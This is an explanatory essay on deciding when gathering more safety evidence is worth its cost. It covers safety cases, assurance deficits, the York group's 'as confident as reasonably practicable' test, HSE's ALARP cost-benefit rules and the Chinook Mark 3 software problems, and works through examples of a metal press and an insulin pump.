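# Deciding whether more safety evidence is worth its cost: calculation and judgement

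## Safety cases, gaps in evidence and the test of reasonable practicability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Developers write safety cases for military equipment, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, and more recently for AI systems. No developer knows everything that bears on a system's safety, so every safety case has gaps. Closing a gap takes time and money, because someone has to run more tests, analyse more code or watch the system in use for longer.

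Some gaps in the evidence are so serious that the system cannot go into service while they remain, and others matter so little that nobody need spend anything on them. Between those extremes, a developer may leave a gap open only if the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. Somebody has to judge this, and so decide when the developer may stop gathering evidence. British engineers described the problem in roughly this way in 2009, while working out how to assess the software in military equipment. They borrowed the idea from British safety law, where courts and regulators had long applied a similar test to risk.

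### What a safety case contains

British engineers often use the definition of a safety case in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), a contract standard better known as Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4. By this definition, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it holds only for a given application in a given environment. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two.

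For example, a metal press in a workshop might have a guard over its opening and software that cuts the power when anyone lifts the guard. The developer's top claim is that the press is acceptably safe for trained operators in this workshop. That claim is too broad for any single document to support, so the developer breaks it into claims that each of the two listed hazards, crushed hands and electric shock, is under control. The claim about crushed hands breaks into two narrower claims, that the guard covers the whole opening and that the software cuts the power in time whenever the guard is up. These are narrow enough to support with evidence, the first with an inspection report and the second with a test report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the reports back up to the top claim.

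Engineers often draw the tree as a diagram. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes one common notation, in which a claim is a "goal", the step that breaks it up is a "strategy" and a piece of evidence is a "solution".

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues point out in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that a developer who draws such a tree asserts every link in it as well as every claim. The developer of the press asserts that controlling the two hazards is enough to make the press safe, that the hazard list is the right one for this press, and that the test report supports the claim about the software. Any of these assertions can be false even if every document in the file is accurate. For example, if the press can also throw out metal fragments, the hazard list is incomplete and the top claim no longer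 follows.

### Why gaps always remain

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim in a safety case is true. A developer may feel certain about the press software and still have no assurance if nobody has tested it. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a safety claim. Even a small gap can do this, and Menon, Hawkins and colleagues call such deficits "almost inevitable" in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*. They reason that nobody can collect all the information that could matter, which includes facts about the code, the equipment around it and the way people will use it.

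Assumptions are one source of deficits. The developer of the press may assume that operators will not tape down the guard switch to work faster, without ever having watched a night shift to check.

Incomplete test coverage is another gap in the evidence. Suppose the press software reads forty on-off signals. They can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and a test rig running a thousand combinations a second would need about 35 years to try each one once. Testing the different orders in which the signals can arrive would take longer still. The developer therefore tests a sample and infers the rest.

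The tools and people that produce the evidence are also imperfect. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways a test report can be misleading. The test cases may fail to capture the safety requirement, or the rule for judging whether a result is correct may be wrong. Testers may depart from the procedure or test a different version of the software by mistake, and someone may corrupt the results between collection and analysis. A developer can guard against each of these problems, but the safeguards are also open to doubt.

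Hawkins and colleagues compare deficits to blind spots, because the missing evidence, once gathered, may either support the claim or undermine it. A deficit therefore does not mean that anything is wrong with the system. Evidence that could undermine a claim in the safety case is called counter-evidence. Their example is a program that must always return a value. If nobody has analysed the order in which its instructions run, nobody knows whether it contains an infinite loop that would sometimes stop it from returning one. The developer should then ask how likely it is that the analysis would reveal such a loop. Menon and colleagues add that other projects can help answer this question. If engineers on similar systems found problems in the same blind spot, the developer has reason to take the gap more seriously.

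### Risk and confidence

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is Britain's regulator of workplace safety. Its guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, written mainly for new HSE staff, defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard will actually do harm, together with a measure of that harm. Fitting a guard to a press lowers the risk because fewer hands get into the opening. Running another thousand tests on the press's software does not in itself change the risk, only what the developer knows about it. The tests can lead to a lower risk only if people act on the results, for instance by repairing a fault that the tests exposed.

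Risk and confidence can also vary independently. An old press with a poor guard may have a long accident record, which lets its owner be very confident that the risk is high. A new press may have flawless software and a low risk, but if nobody has examined the software, the developer has no grounds to claim that the risk is low.

Developers commonly mix claims about safety with the reasons for believing them in one argument, and Hawkins and colleagues blame this for much of what goes wrong in safety cases. When developers may include anything that might bear on safety, they add material "just in case", and the argument grows until reviewers cannot find its weak points. Hawkins and colleagues propose writing two linked arguments instead. The safety argument covers only what acts on the hazards, such as a guard or a power cut-off. A separate confidence argument, attached to the individual links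 of the first, gives the reasons for believing it. In the confidence argument, the developer has to persuade a sceptical reader that each assertion is justified, that the remaining deficits have been identified, and that they are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical drug infusion pump, which makes it easy to follow but does not test whether it improves real safety cases.

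In the last part of that confidence argument, a developer has to defend the decision to stop gathering evidence. Judging the remaining gaps "too small to cause concern" requires a standard, and British safety law already had one for risk, the test of reasonable practicability.

### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and is the British test of whether a risk has been reduced far enough. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes it as weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The test deliberately favours safety, because an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when it costs more than its benefit is worth in money. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is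 obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

Most decisions are less clear-cut than the examples of the knees and the explosion, and HSE says no simple formula settles them. In the great majority of cases, its inspectors compare what an employer does with established good practice. They weigh risk against cost when the situation is complex or the technology is too new for good practice to exist. HSE also warns its staff that a risk can meet the ALARP test and still lead to an accident, because some risk remains unless the activity stops.

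The test applies mainly to the middle of three bands of risk. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's text on major accident hazards, traces the bands to a document on nuclear power stations that HSE published in 1992. HSE developed them further in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The top band contains intolerable risks, which the Ministry of Defence in 2007 called "unacceptable" and would bear only in exceptional circumstances. The bottom band contains broadly acceptable risks, which are low enough that nobody has to demonstrate that they are ALARP. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if someone has shown that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

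### The defence standard that set goals

If a standard lists the analyses and tests that a supplier must carry out, the supplier can stop gathering evidence when the list is finished, whatever doubts remain. British defence standards used to work largely in this way. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes the change that came with Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence released in January 2005. The ministry stopped mandating specific processes and instead asked suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases, with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. Issue 4, of June 2007, kept this approach, clarified the text and dropped Issue 3's interim label.

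This gave suppliers more freedom, but they no longer had a definite point at which they had done enough. Under Issue 4 a contractor had to argue that the evidence was sufficient to show that the system was safe. The amount and quality of evidence had to be in proportion to the potential risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar the circumstances were. A contractor could learn from this that a missile launcher needs more evidence than a field kitchen, but not how much either needs. The contractor and the responsible official at the ministry accepted a risk when both thought the evidence was sufficient, and if they could not agree they went to an independent arbitrator.

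The problem was worst for software, which had its own standard, Defence Standard 00-55. The ministry declared that standard obsolete in April 2005, expecting guidance under 00-56 to replace it. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), such guidance "proved elusive despite a number of attempts". Menon and colleagues mention that its absence affected the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter project, whose team had difficulty determining whether the engine control software and the cockpit display software were safe. The ministry commissioned guidance from the Software Systems Engineering Initiative at the University of York, and the York group completed a first version in August 2009.

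### As confident as reasonably practicable

The York group responded by treating confidence much as British law treats risk. Since some assurance deficits will always remain, Menon and colleagues ask whether each one is justified. They sort deficits into three bands, named after the bands for risk, by how much each deficit could affect the claimed risk position. This position is what the safety case asserts about the hazards, their estimated risk and how they are managed. Nothing can justify an intolerable deficit, and a broadly acceptable one needs no further work. A tolerable deficit has more than negligible impact, and the developer may accept it only if the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to the impact of leaving it. They named the test ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable".

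In the press example, the developer might have tested the guard switch only at room temperature, although the workshop has no heating. A day of testing in a cold chamber would show whether the switch works in the cold and would cost very little, so the developer has no excuse for leaving that gap. A mathematical proof that the software always cuts the power might take a year. If a second switch, independent of the software, also cuts the power, the developer could reasonably argue that the proof is not worth a year's work, but that argument would be much weaker without the second switch.

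The parallel with ALARP is helpful but not exact. Someone who buys a guard knows roughly what it will do, but much of a test's worth depends on its result, which the buyer does not know in advance. The benefit of more confidence is therefore harder to estimate than the benefit of less risk. Menon and colleagues thought that a developer could in theory do a formal cost-benefit analysis, but that a qualitative comparison would be more useful in many cases.

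In practice, a developer who wants to stop gathering evidence can nearly always find reasons to do so. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Richard Hawkins, a member of the York group, still lists confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. A justification for leaving a deficit open can suffer from all three, especially if its author writes it after the budget has run out.

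Defence Standard 00-56 is still in use, and the latest version of its main part is Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). It keeps the same definition of a safety case, and contractors still choose their own methods and justify them. The ministry now also requires them to use engineering activities that can detect counter-evidence. The ministry again has a separate standard for software. It accepts that with machine learning a contractor may be unable to trace a safety requirement to the part of the software that meets it, and will then need another argument.

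The ministry is more direct about gaps in evidence than it was in 2007. Where the evidence falls short, the contractor must give a rationale for operating the system anyway and explain how to mitigate the remaining risk. A contractor who cannot give a rationale must raise the problem with the ministry, and only the ministry's accountable official may judge whether the risk is tolerable and ALARP. The clause does not specify how large a shortfall can be justified by a rationale, or how much the contractor should first spend trying to close it.

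## Judging how much a gap matters and what could be done about it

To apply the York group's test, a developer has to estimate the impact of leaving a gap open. The group devised a method for this, but it only works on gaps that someone has noticed.

### Finding the gaps

A developer can easily overlook missing evidence because nothing in the file shows that it is missing. Chemical engineers have a similar problem with plant faults that nobody has thought of, and they address it with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant one part at a time and applies a fixed list of guidewords, such as "no", "less", "as well as" and "other than". For a cooling pipe, "less" prompts the team to consider what would happen if too little coolant flowed.

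In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly apply similar guidewords to the work that produces a piece of evidence. For a set of functional test results, they examine the people, tools, instructions and test cases involved. "Less", applied to the people, could mean that the testers were not competent enough. "As well as" could mean that the developers also did the testing, so nobody independent checked their work. "Other than", applied to the test cases, could mean that someone wrote down the wrong expected output, in which case the software can pass every test and still lack the required function.

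The same words can also be applied to the argument itself. Menon and colleagues point out that a developer can lose information at every step, whether wording a claim, choosing a strategy, stating an assumption or selecting evidence. For the metal press, applying "less" to the hazard list would prompt someone to look for missing hazards, such as flying fragments. Applying "other than" to "trained operators" would prompt them to ask whether the cleaners ever switch the press on.

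### Rating the impact

A search of this kind produces a long list with many trivial entries. Menon and colleagues describe a two-stage method for identifying the serious ones.

The developer first works out how much the claimed risk position depends on the claim that has the gap. Some parts of a system do more than others to keep people safe. Menon and colleagues give the example of a voter, a component that compares the outputs of several redundant computers and passes on the majority answer. If one of three computers fails, the other two outvote it, but if the voter fails, no other component corrects the error. The developer therefore needs more confidence in claims about the voter than in claims about any single computer. Many projects have already set safety integrity requirements, which specify how dependable each safety function must be, and the developer can use these to rank the claims.

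The developer then works out how much the missing information would increase confidence in the claim. A practical way to judge this is to consider what would still support the claim without it. Suppose nobody has reviewed the source code of the press software. The claim is still well supported if the developer has thorough tests and a mathematical proof that the software cuts the power, but the review matters much more if the developer has only a few tests.

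A gap has a large impact only if the safety case depends heavily on a claim and that claim depends heavily on the missing information. A gap that casts doubt on whether the list of hazards is complete is usually worse than one that casts doubt on a single risk estimate, because nobody has estimated or controlled the risk from a hazard that isn't on the list.

The result places the gap in one of the three bands: broadly acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. Menon and colleagues call a gap in the middle band only "potentially" tolerable, because the developer has not yet compared its impact with the cost of addressing it.

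A gap's rating applies only to the system being assessed. Suppose nobody has run the press software for more than eight hours at a stretch, so nobody knows whether it slows down after a day or two. In a workshop that switches the press off every evening, the gap is negligible because the software never runs for that long. In a factory that runs the press around the clock, the claim that the software cuts the power depends on the missing information. The gap may still be tolerable there if a second switch, independent of the software, also cuts the power, but an assessor could reasonably call it intolerable if only the software stops the press from closing on someone's hand.

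Menon and colleagues conclude that even a well-tried argument pattern cannot count as sufficient in advance. The developer has to adapt it to each system and rate its gaps again.

### Two grounds for leaving a gap open

After rating a gap, a developer who wants to leave it open still has to persuade a sceptical reader that this is acceptable. The template from Hawkins and colleagues requires at least one of two arguments for each remaining gap. The first is that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, so closing the gap would probably turn up nothing bad. The second is that the rest of the safety argument has low sensitivity to the gap, meaning that it would still hold even if the missing evidence turned out to be unfavourable.

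They illustrate both with the hypothetical insulin pump. The safety case refers throughout to a document that describes the pump's design, and if the document is wrong, the argument may not apply to the actual pump. One gap is that nobody has shown that the ordinary commercial word processor used to write the document did not corrupt the text. On counter-evidence, the developer argues that users have not reported such faults in the program. On sensitivity, the developer argues that engineers also test and analyse the finished pump, so an error in the document would show up as a mismatch between the two.

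Another gap is that patients may alter their pumps, in which case even a perfect design document would no longer describe the pump accurately. The developer argues that these patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's self-checks during operation would probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm.

In both cases the argument about counter-evidence relies on nobody having reported a problem, which is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed and reported one. Word processors have millions of users, many of whom would complain about corrupted text, but a patient who has modified an insulin pump may have good reason to keep quiet about it.

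The sensitivity arguments are stronger, but they work only if other parts of the safety case are independent of the gap. Suppose the word processor changed a maximum dose from 2.5 units to 25, and the engineers then built the pump and wrote the tests from the corrupted document. The pump would match the document and pass the tests. The argument works only if somebody also checks the dose against a source that isn't derived from that file. The pump's self-checks have a similar limit, because a patient who can alter the pump may be able to alter the checks too.

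A developer who relies on only one of the two grounds is usually safer relying on low sensitivity than on counter-evidence being unlikely. Low sensitivity means that nothing important depends on the missing information, so its content hardly matters. A developer who calls counter-evidence unlikely when a great deal depends on the missing information is predicting what evidence that nobody has seen would show.

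### Gaps that run through the whole argument

Rating gaps one at a time can also make a shared weakness look small. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to check whether separate lines of argument have the same gap, since a single discovery could then undermine all of them.

Sensitivity analysis can help find these weaknesses. An analyst assigns a confidence level to each part of the safety case, then changes one level at a time and sees how much confidence in the top claim changes. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of an algorithm backed by test results and a formal proof. They are 90% confident that the testers ran and recorded the tests correctly. They give the tests only 17% weight as support for the claim, because no finite set of tests is likely to cover everything the algorithm might do. The proof would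 carry full weight if it were correct, but no expert has finished checking it, so they are 50% confident in it.

If the two pieces of evidence support the claim independently and are the only grounds for believing it, confidence in the claim is 1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1.00), or about 58%. Raising confidence in the test records by ten percentage points would add less than one point to this figure, while the same increase for the proof would add more than eight. The developer should therefore pay for an expert to check the proof before spending more on the tests.

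An ordinary safety case is structured as a tree, which does not show when several branches depend on the same person or instrument. Hobbs and colleagues became interested in this problem after someone discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, when the safety case had already been issued. They built an example safety case for a train control system, with 42 pieces of evidence, and recorded who had approved each document and when. Their program flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer, Jane Green, had approved less than three hours after it was submitted. Green had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and when the program treated all her approvals as doubtful, confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%.

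The decimals in that figure mean little because the calculation starts from rough estimates. Hobbs and colleagues treat the estimates as starting points and look at ratios between results, which is enough to rank the doubts. In this example, the developer would learn that a second reviewer for Green's reports might be worth more than another month of testing.

### Four ways to deal with a gap

Hawkins and colleagues list four things a developer can do about a gap. The most obvious is to gather more evidence, for instance by testing more of the software's functions. In the round-the-clock factory, the developer of the press could run the software for three months and measure whether it slows down.

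Alternatively, the developer can change the design so that safety depends less on what is unknown. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding a hardware backup when it isn't practicable to show that the software is dependable enough. On the press, this could be a second switch. The switch would provide no new evidence about the software, but it would make a slow response less likely to cause someone to lose a hand.

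A developer can also restrict how people use the system. If the operators restart the press at the beginning of every eight-hour shift, the software never runs longer than it did in testing.

The remaining option is to change the argument, either by adding an independent source of evidence, which overlaps with gathering more evidence, or by rewording the claim so that the existing evidence supports it. Hawkins and Kelly warn that a reworded claim may no longer support the claims above it, and they expect most changes in practice to be to the stated context and assumptions. For example, the developer of the press could claim only that the software cuts the power in time during the first eight hours after a restart. The tests support that claim, but the safety argument now relies on somebody restarting the press at least every eight hours while it is in use, and the operators need to be told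 about this restriction.

The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* gives a similar list, but with accepting the risk instead of changing the argument. Accepting the risk costs nothing at the time, so the York test requires a developer to justify it.

All these responses draw on the same budget. Suppose the three-month test costs £30,000 and a second switch costs £500 per press. If the developer expects to sell ten presses, the switches cost £5,000 and the test looks extravagant. For a thousand presses, the switches cost £500,000 and the test looks cheap, because the developer pays for it only once. However, the test may reveal a fault that the developer then has to pay to repair. A second switch protects the operator against many software faults, including some nobody has thought of, but somebody has to show that the switch itself works.

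Showing that more testing would cost too much is not enough to justify leaving the gap open. Menon and colleagues compare the gap's impact with the cost of measures to address it, and testing is only one such measure. For example, a £500 switch might deal with most of the problem even if a three-month test is too expensive.

The choice also becomes harder as a project goes on. In Menon and colleagues' account, a project enters a "containment phase" when the developers have a gap that they cannot justify and do not expect planned work to close. Managers may then add new assurance tasks to the plan. If that is not feasible, they may look for protection elsewhere in the system, but this needs cooperation from outside developers and approval across the entire system. Sometimes they have to halt development until the gap is smaller, because work built on the doubtful part could be worthless. If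 nobody can reduce the gap, they have to consider changing the setting in which the software will operate.

### The Chinook Mark 3

The Ministry of Defence tried or considered all four responses on the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter. *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, covers the early history. In 1995 the ministry decided to buy eight Chinooks with better range, navigation and night vision for £259 million. The new displays did not fit the existing cockpit, and the ministry could not afford the fully digital cockpit that the Dutch air force had bought, so it chose a hybrid of old dials and new digital displays.

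The ministry expected to argue that the electronics were safe because they resembled the Dutch ones, so the contract did not require anyone to analyse the software to British defence standards. But no other helicopter had this hybrid cockpit, and the argument failed. By December 2001 the ministry had accepted all eight helicopters, which met the contract, but nobody could show that the flight instruments met the required standards.

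More evidence was hard to get. A main electronics contractor eventually offered access to some of its software data, but the analysis would have been slow and expensive. It might also have failed, because the older software did not suit the techniques that engineers use to confirm that a design is robust. The ministry meanwhile restricted the helicopters to flying above 500 feet, clear of cloud, in conditions where pilots could navigate by looking outside, without needing the displays. Under those limits the helicopters could be used only for limited flight trials. The auditors estimated that it would cost another £127 million to bring them up to the standard of the existing fleet by mid-2007.

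In March 2007 the ministry cancelled Fix to Field, its project to make the helicopters operational, and decided to convert them to the older Mark 2 standard instead. According to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters*, this change would make them available two years sooner, though with less capability, and bring the total cost to about £422 million. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reported that Fix to Field would have cost £85 million more, although the auditors considered it affordable and technically mature. The auditors also found that the ministry had decided quickly, under pressure to get more helicopters to Afghanistan, and without the detailed analysis it would usually do for such a large investment.

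Edward Leigh, the chairman who presented the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), traced the trouble to the decision to buy the helicopters without securing access to the software's source code. The ministry could presumably have negotiated access more easily before signing the contract than after delivery. Leigh also said that the shortage of helicopters had increased the risk to British troops in Afghanistan. An assessment that counted only the risk in the cockpit would have missed that the restriction, while preventing crews from relying on doubtful displays, also kept the helicopters from soldiers who needed them.

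### Lifting restrictions as experience builds up

A restriction can be temporary. The University of York describes an incremental approach, in which a developer puts a new system into service under limits that keep the risk acceptable despite the gaps. The developer then relaxes or removes the limits as operation supplies more information. The system does useful work in the meantime, and the developer gets evidence that a test rig could not provide.

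Strigini (2025) uses invented figures to illustrate how much a record of safe operation can be worth. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident no more than once in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one every hundred flights. A passenger on a brand-new model cannot tell which kind it is, and so has to accept an accident risk of up to about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance that the model is one of the unsafe 10%.

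If the model then completes 500 flights without an accident, the probability that it is a bad model drops from 10% to about 0.07%, because a bad model has only about a 0.7% chance of completing that many safely. The estimated risk on the next flight falls to about seven in a million. But getting this evidence requires making the first 500 flights, and on the same figures there is nearly a 10% chance of an accident during them. Restrictions are most valuable in that early period, if they can make an accident less likely or less deadly.

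The calculation assumes that the later flights are like the earlier ones. Restrictions can break this assumption, because they keep the system out of the conditions that people are unsure about. The Chinook pilots could have flown for years in clear air, looking out of the window, without showing that the displays were safe to rely on in cloud. To learn about the displays from those flights, someone would have had to record the readings and compare them with independent instruments.

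Similarly, if the operators restart the press every eight hours, a year of safe operation gives no evidence about what the software does in its ninth hour. The developer can lengthen the permitted run in steps, from eight hours to twelve and then to twenty-four, with an engineer watching whenever the press passes its previous limit. Strigini also holds that safe operation is reassuring only if it is free of surprises and strictly monitored. If the press has slowed down, that is counter-evidence even if no one has been injured.

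### Bands without numerical boundaries

The weak point of the York method is that nobody has defined where one band ends and the next begins. Engineers can express a risk as a yearly chance of death and draw a line at some figure, but missing knowledge has no such unit. Two competent assessors can therefore read the same safety case and place the same gap in different bands. The upper boundary matters most, because the cost of closing a gap is irrelevant above it but may determine whether the gap has to be closed below it. This gives a developer a motive to call a gap tolerable when closing it would be expensive. Menon and colleagues advise anyone who cannot form a judgement to bring in an expert, but the expert has to work with the same undefined boundaries.

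Hawkins and Kelly (2012) report in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* that suppliers to earlier large defence projects had inconsistent ideas of an acceptable approach to software safety. Some provided too little evidence, and the company putting the whole system together often had to do a lot of expensive extra work.

Hawkins and Kelly tried to reduce the disagreement by describing, in words, how much uncertainty could remain at each of four levels of software criticality. At the low level, the remaining uncertainty could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, but not one anybody would expect in normal operation. At the medium level, a breach could happen only in exceptional circumstances that the supplier has defined. At the high level, the supplier must have taken all reasonably practicable steps, and any remaining uncertainty must be unlikely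 to lead to a breach. At the critical level, no uncertainty may remain.

These descriptions are more useful to assessors than the three bands. When a supplier has to list the exceptional circumstances, an assessor can check the list. But "unlikely" is still open to interpretation, and the critical level conflicts with the York group's premise that some uncertainty about software always remains. An assessor who applied that level literally would have to reject all critical software, so in practice assessors have to decide how much uncertainty is small enough to treat as none.

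Another approach is to leave the bands as they are and make assessors record their reasons. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers on doubts about safety cases and how people document them. They found that assessors often leave the justification for a doubt implicit, so reviewers have to rely on their own interpretation. They propose a standard card for each doubt, with entries for its severity and likelihood, the reasons for pursuing or dismissing it, and the risk that remains after any remedy. They have applied the cards to two case studies but left user studies for later, so it is not known whether assessors who fill them in agree more often. The cards should at least make it easier to see where two assessors disagree, for example over how likely counter-evidence is.

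Putting numbers on the bands would not remove the disagreement either, if the same assessors supplied them. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get consistent confidence levels from experts, and that software can easily combine several rough guesses into one very precise result.

How much the disagreement matters depends largely on the price of the alternatives. If a £500 switch deals with the gap in the press, the developer can fit it without anyone settling which band the gap was in. On the Chinook every response was expensive, and whether pilots could rely on the displays in cloud depended on how serious somebody judged the missing software evidence to be.

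## How far spending should rise with impact

Once a developer has placed a gap in the tolerable band, they must compare the cost of closing it with the harm it could do if left open. Under the York group's test, the greater the gap's impact, the more the developer should spend on closing it. A developer needs a much better reason to skip a day of testing on the switch that stops the press than on an indicator lamp. Judges set this rule for physical risks, and HSE later attached rough numbers to it.

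### The coal mine case

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was "reasonably practicable" to secure the roof and walls of an underground mine road. HSE treats this as the key case because the courts have given little other guidance on the phrase's meaning. Lord Justice Tucker weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and held that cost should count for less as the risk grows. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble. A mine owner could refuse a measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

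Asquith also put the burden of proof on the owner. An owner who cannot show a gross disproportion has to take the measure, even if nobody else can show that it is worth the money.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the comparison as a ratio. A measure is not reasonably practicable if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit above which a cost is grossly disproportionate. If a guard would prevent £10,000 worth of harm and the factor is 3, the employer has to fit the guard at any price up to £30,000.

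Under this formula, the spending limit rises in proportion to the benefit even if the factor stays the same. HSE believes the factor should rise too, so that the limit rises faster than the risk. Suppose removing a small risk has a benefit of £10,000 and the factor is 2. The limit is then £20,000. If the risk were ten times as great, the benefit would be £100,000, and a factor of 10 would bring the limit to £1 million, fifty times as much. HSE bases the rising factor on Tucker's remark about cost and acknowledges that there is no authoritative case law on the question.

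### Rules of thumb and a chemical plant

HSE has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross. It leaves this to case-by-case judgement, but cites some rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors started from the figures HSE gave to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s, which were a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar figures.

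The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review for the government, describes a sliding scale in the nuclear industry, with the factor falling from 10 for an installation that only just meets the regulator's minimum for new facilities to 1 at the level where inspectors stop pressing for improvements. A factor of 1 lets an operator refuse any measure that costs more than its benefits are worth, which is hard to reconcile with HSE's insistence that the disproportion must always be gross.

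HSE's checklist gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values the prevention of one death at £1,336,800, a permanent injury at £207,200, a serious injury at £20,500 and a slight one at £300, so the explosion would do about £37.1 million of harm. The chance of it happening during the plant's life is about 1 in 4,000, which makes the benefit of eliminating the risk £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, which gives a spending limit of about £93,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

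£93,000 is a small sum to set against twenty deaths, and it depends almost entirely on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be about £930,000. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most pessimistic value, a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not a convincing reason to refuse a measure. For example, a £200,000 measure at this plant would cost about 21.5 times its benefit, just over twice the permitted ratio. A company whose estimated accident rate could be wrong by a factor of three could not safely rule it out.

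The casualty values date from the third quarter of 2003, and HSE based them partly on studies from the 1990s. They are averages that cover human cost, lost output and medical treatment. Prices have risen since 2003, and HSE expects the value of preventing a fatality to rise with people's incomes. The £93,000 therefore illustrates the method but is too old to use as a limit today. Doubling every casualty value would double the limit to about £186,000.

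### Which costs and benefits count

An employer who wants to refuse a measure gains by overstating its costs and understating its benefits, so HSE has rules for both.

The employer may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining the measure and of training people to use it, but not the price of a deluxe version when a plain one would do. Business lost during a shutdown also counts if the plant closes solely to fit the measure. If an oil platform stops for a week, HSE lets the company count the interest lost through the delay and some extra running costs, but not the full price of the oil, because the company can sell it later. Inspectors also expect employers to consider doing the work during planned maintenance.

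HSE ignores an employer's size and ability to pay because it wants a level playing field. If the same rule applied to gathering evidence, running out of budget would not be a valid reason to stop, though it is one of the most common. A start-up and a multinational selling the same press would have to run the same tests.

The benefits include preventing deaths, injuries and illnesses among workers, the public and the wider community, and in some industries preventing environmental damage. Avoiding evacuations and emergency call-outs can count as well. If a measure moves part of a risk to someone else, the employer has to subtract that part from the benefits. HSE gives the example of a ventilation system that takes fumes out of a workshop and blows them towards the public.

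Because the factor multiplies only the benefits, the decision can depend on which side of the ratio an item appears. Suppose a measure costs £50,000, prevents £10,000 worth of harm and saves the company £5,000 in repairs. If the company deducts the saving from the cost, the ratio is 45,000 to 10,000, or 4.5. If it counts the saving as a benefit, the ratio is 50,000 to 15,000, or about 3.3. With a factor of 4, the company could refuse the measure under the first calculation but not under the second. HSE normally deducts savings from the cost, but makes an exception for the cost of restoring a plant that itself protects people, such as one that treats hazardous waste.

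Future costs and benefits count for less than immediate ones, but HSE discounts them at different rates. The checklist allows at most 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits and requires at least 3.5% for costs (both 2003 figures). At those rates, a £1,000 maintenance bill due in 25 years counts as about £423 today, while preventing £1,000 worth of harm that same year counts as about £689. The rates differ because HSE expected people to value safety about 2% more each year as living standards rose.

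These rules matter because the person who pays for a measure is often not the person it protects. The developer of the press pays for tests that protect the operator's hand. A developer that considered only its own finances would stop testing when the next test cost more than the lawsuits and lost sales it was likely to prevent. Under the legal test, the developer must also count the operator's injury.

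The ALARP duty, to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, does not require anyone to count the harm that delay causes other people. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles agreed with the nuclear industry and its regulators, states that only the risk and sacrifice associated with a company's own business are relevant to whether it has met the duty. A ratio of sacrifice to risk would therefore leave out the harm to the soldiers who waited for the Chinooks. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce similarly complains that regulators cannot take into account, in individual decisions, the 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent each year. The nuclear regulator has some freedom to consider wider effects when it decides what action to take, but not when it judges whether a company has complied.

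### From risk to confidence

The York group wrote "out of proportion", while Asquith spoke of "gross disproportion". If we read the York phrase literally, a cost of £15,000 against a benefit of £10,000 might be enough to justify stopping. If we read it as shorthand for the legal test, the developer might have to spend £30,000 or even £100,000 for the same benefit.

One argument for the literal reading is that gross disproportion already allows for uncertainty. HSE defends the rising factor mainly as a bias towards safety, but adds that it compensates to some extent for imprecision in the estimates of cost and benefit. Suppose the press engineers' best estimate is that a second switch would prevent £2,000 worth of harm, but they cannot rule out £6,000. If they use £6,000 to be cautious and then apply a factor of 3, they would spend up to £18,000, nine times their best estimate. If a test could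 show which estimate is right, and the developer also tripled the value of that test because the estimates are uncertain, it would be allowing again for the same uncertainty, which the test would remove.

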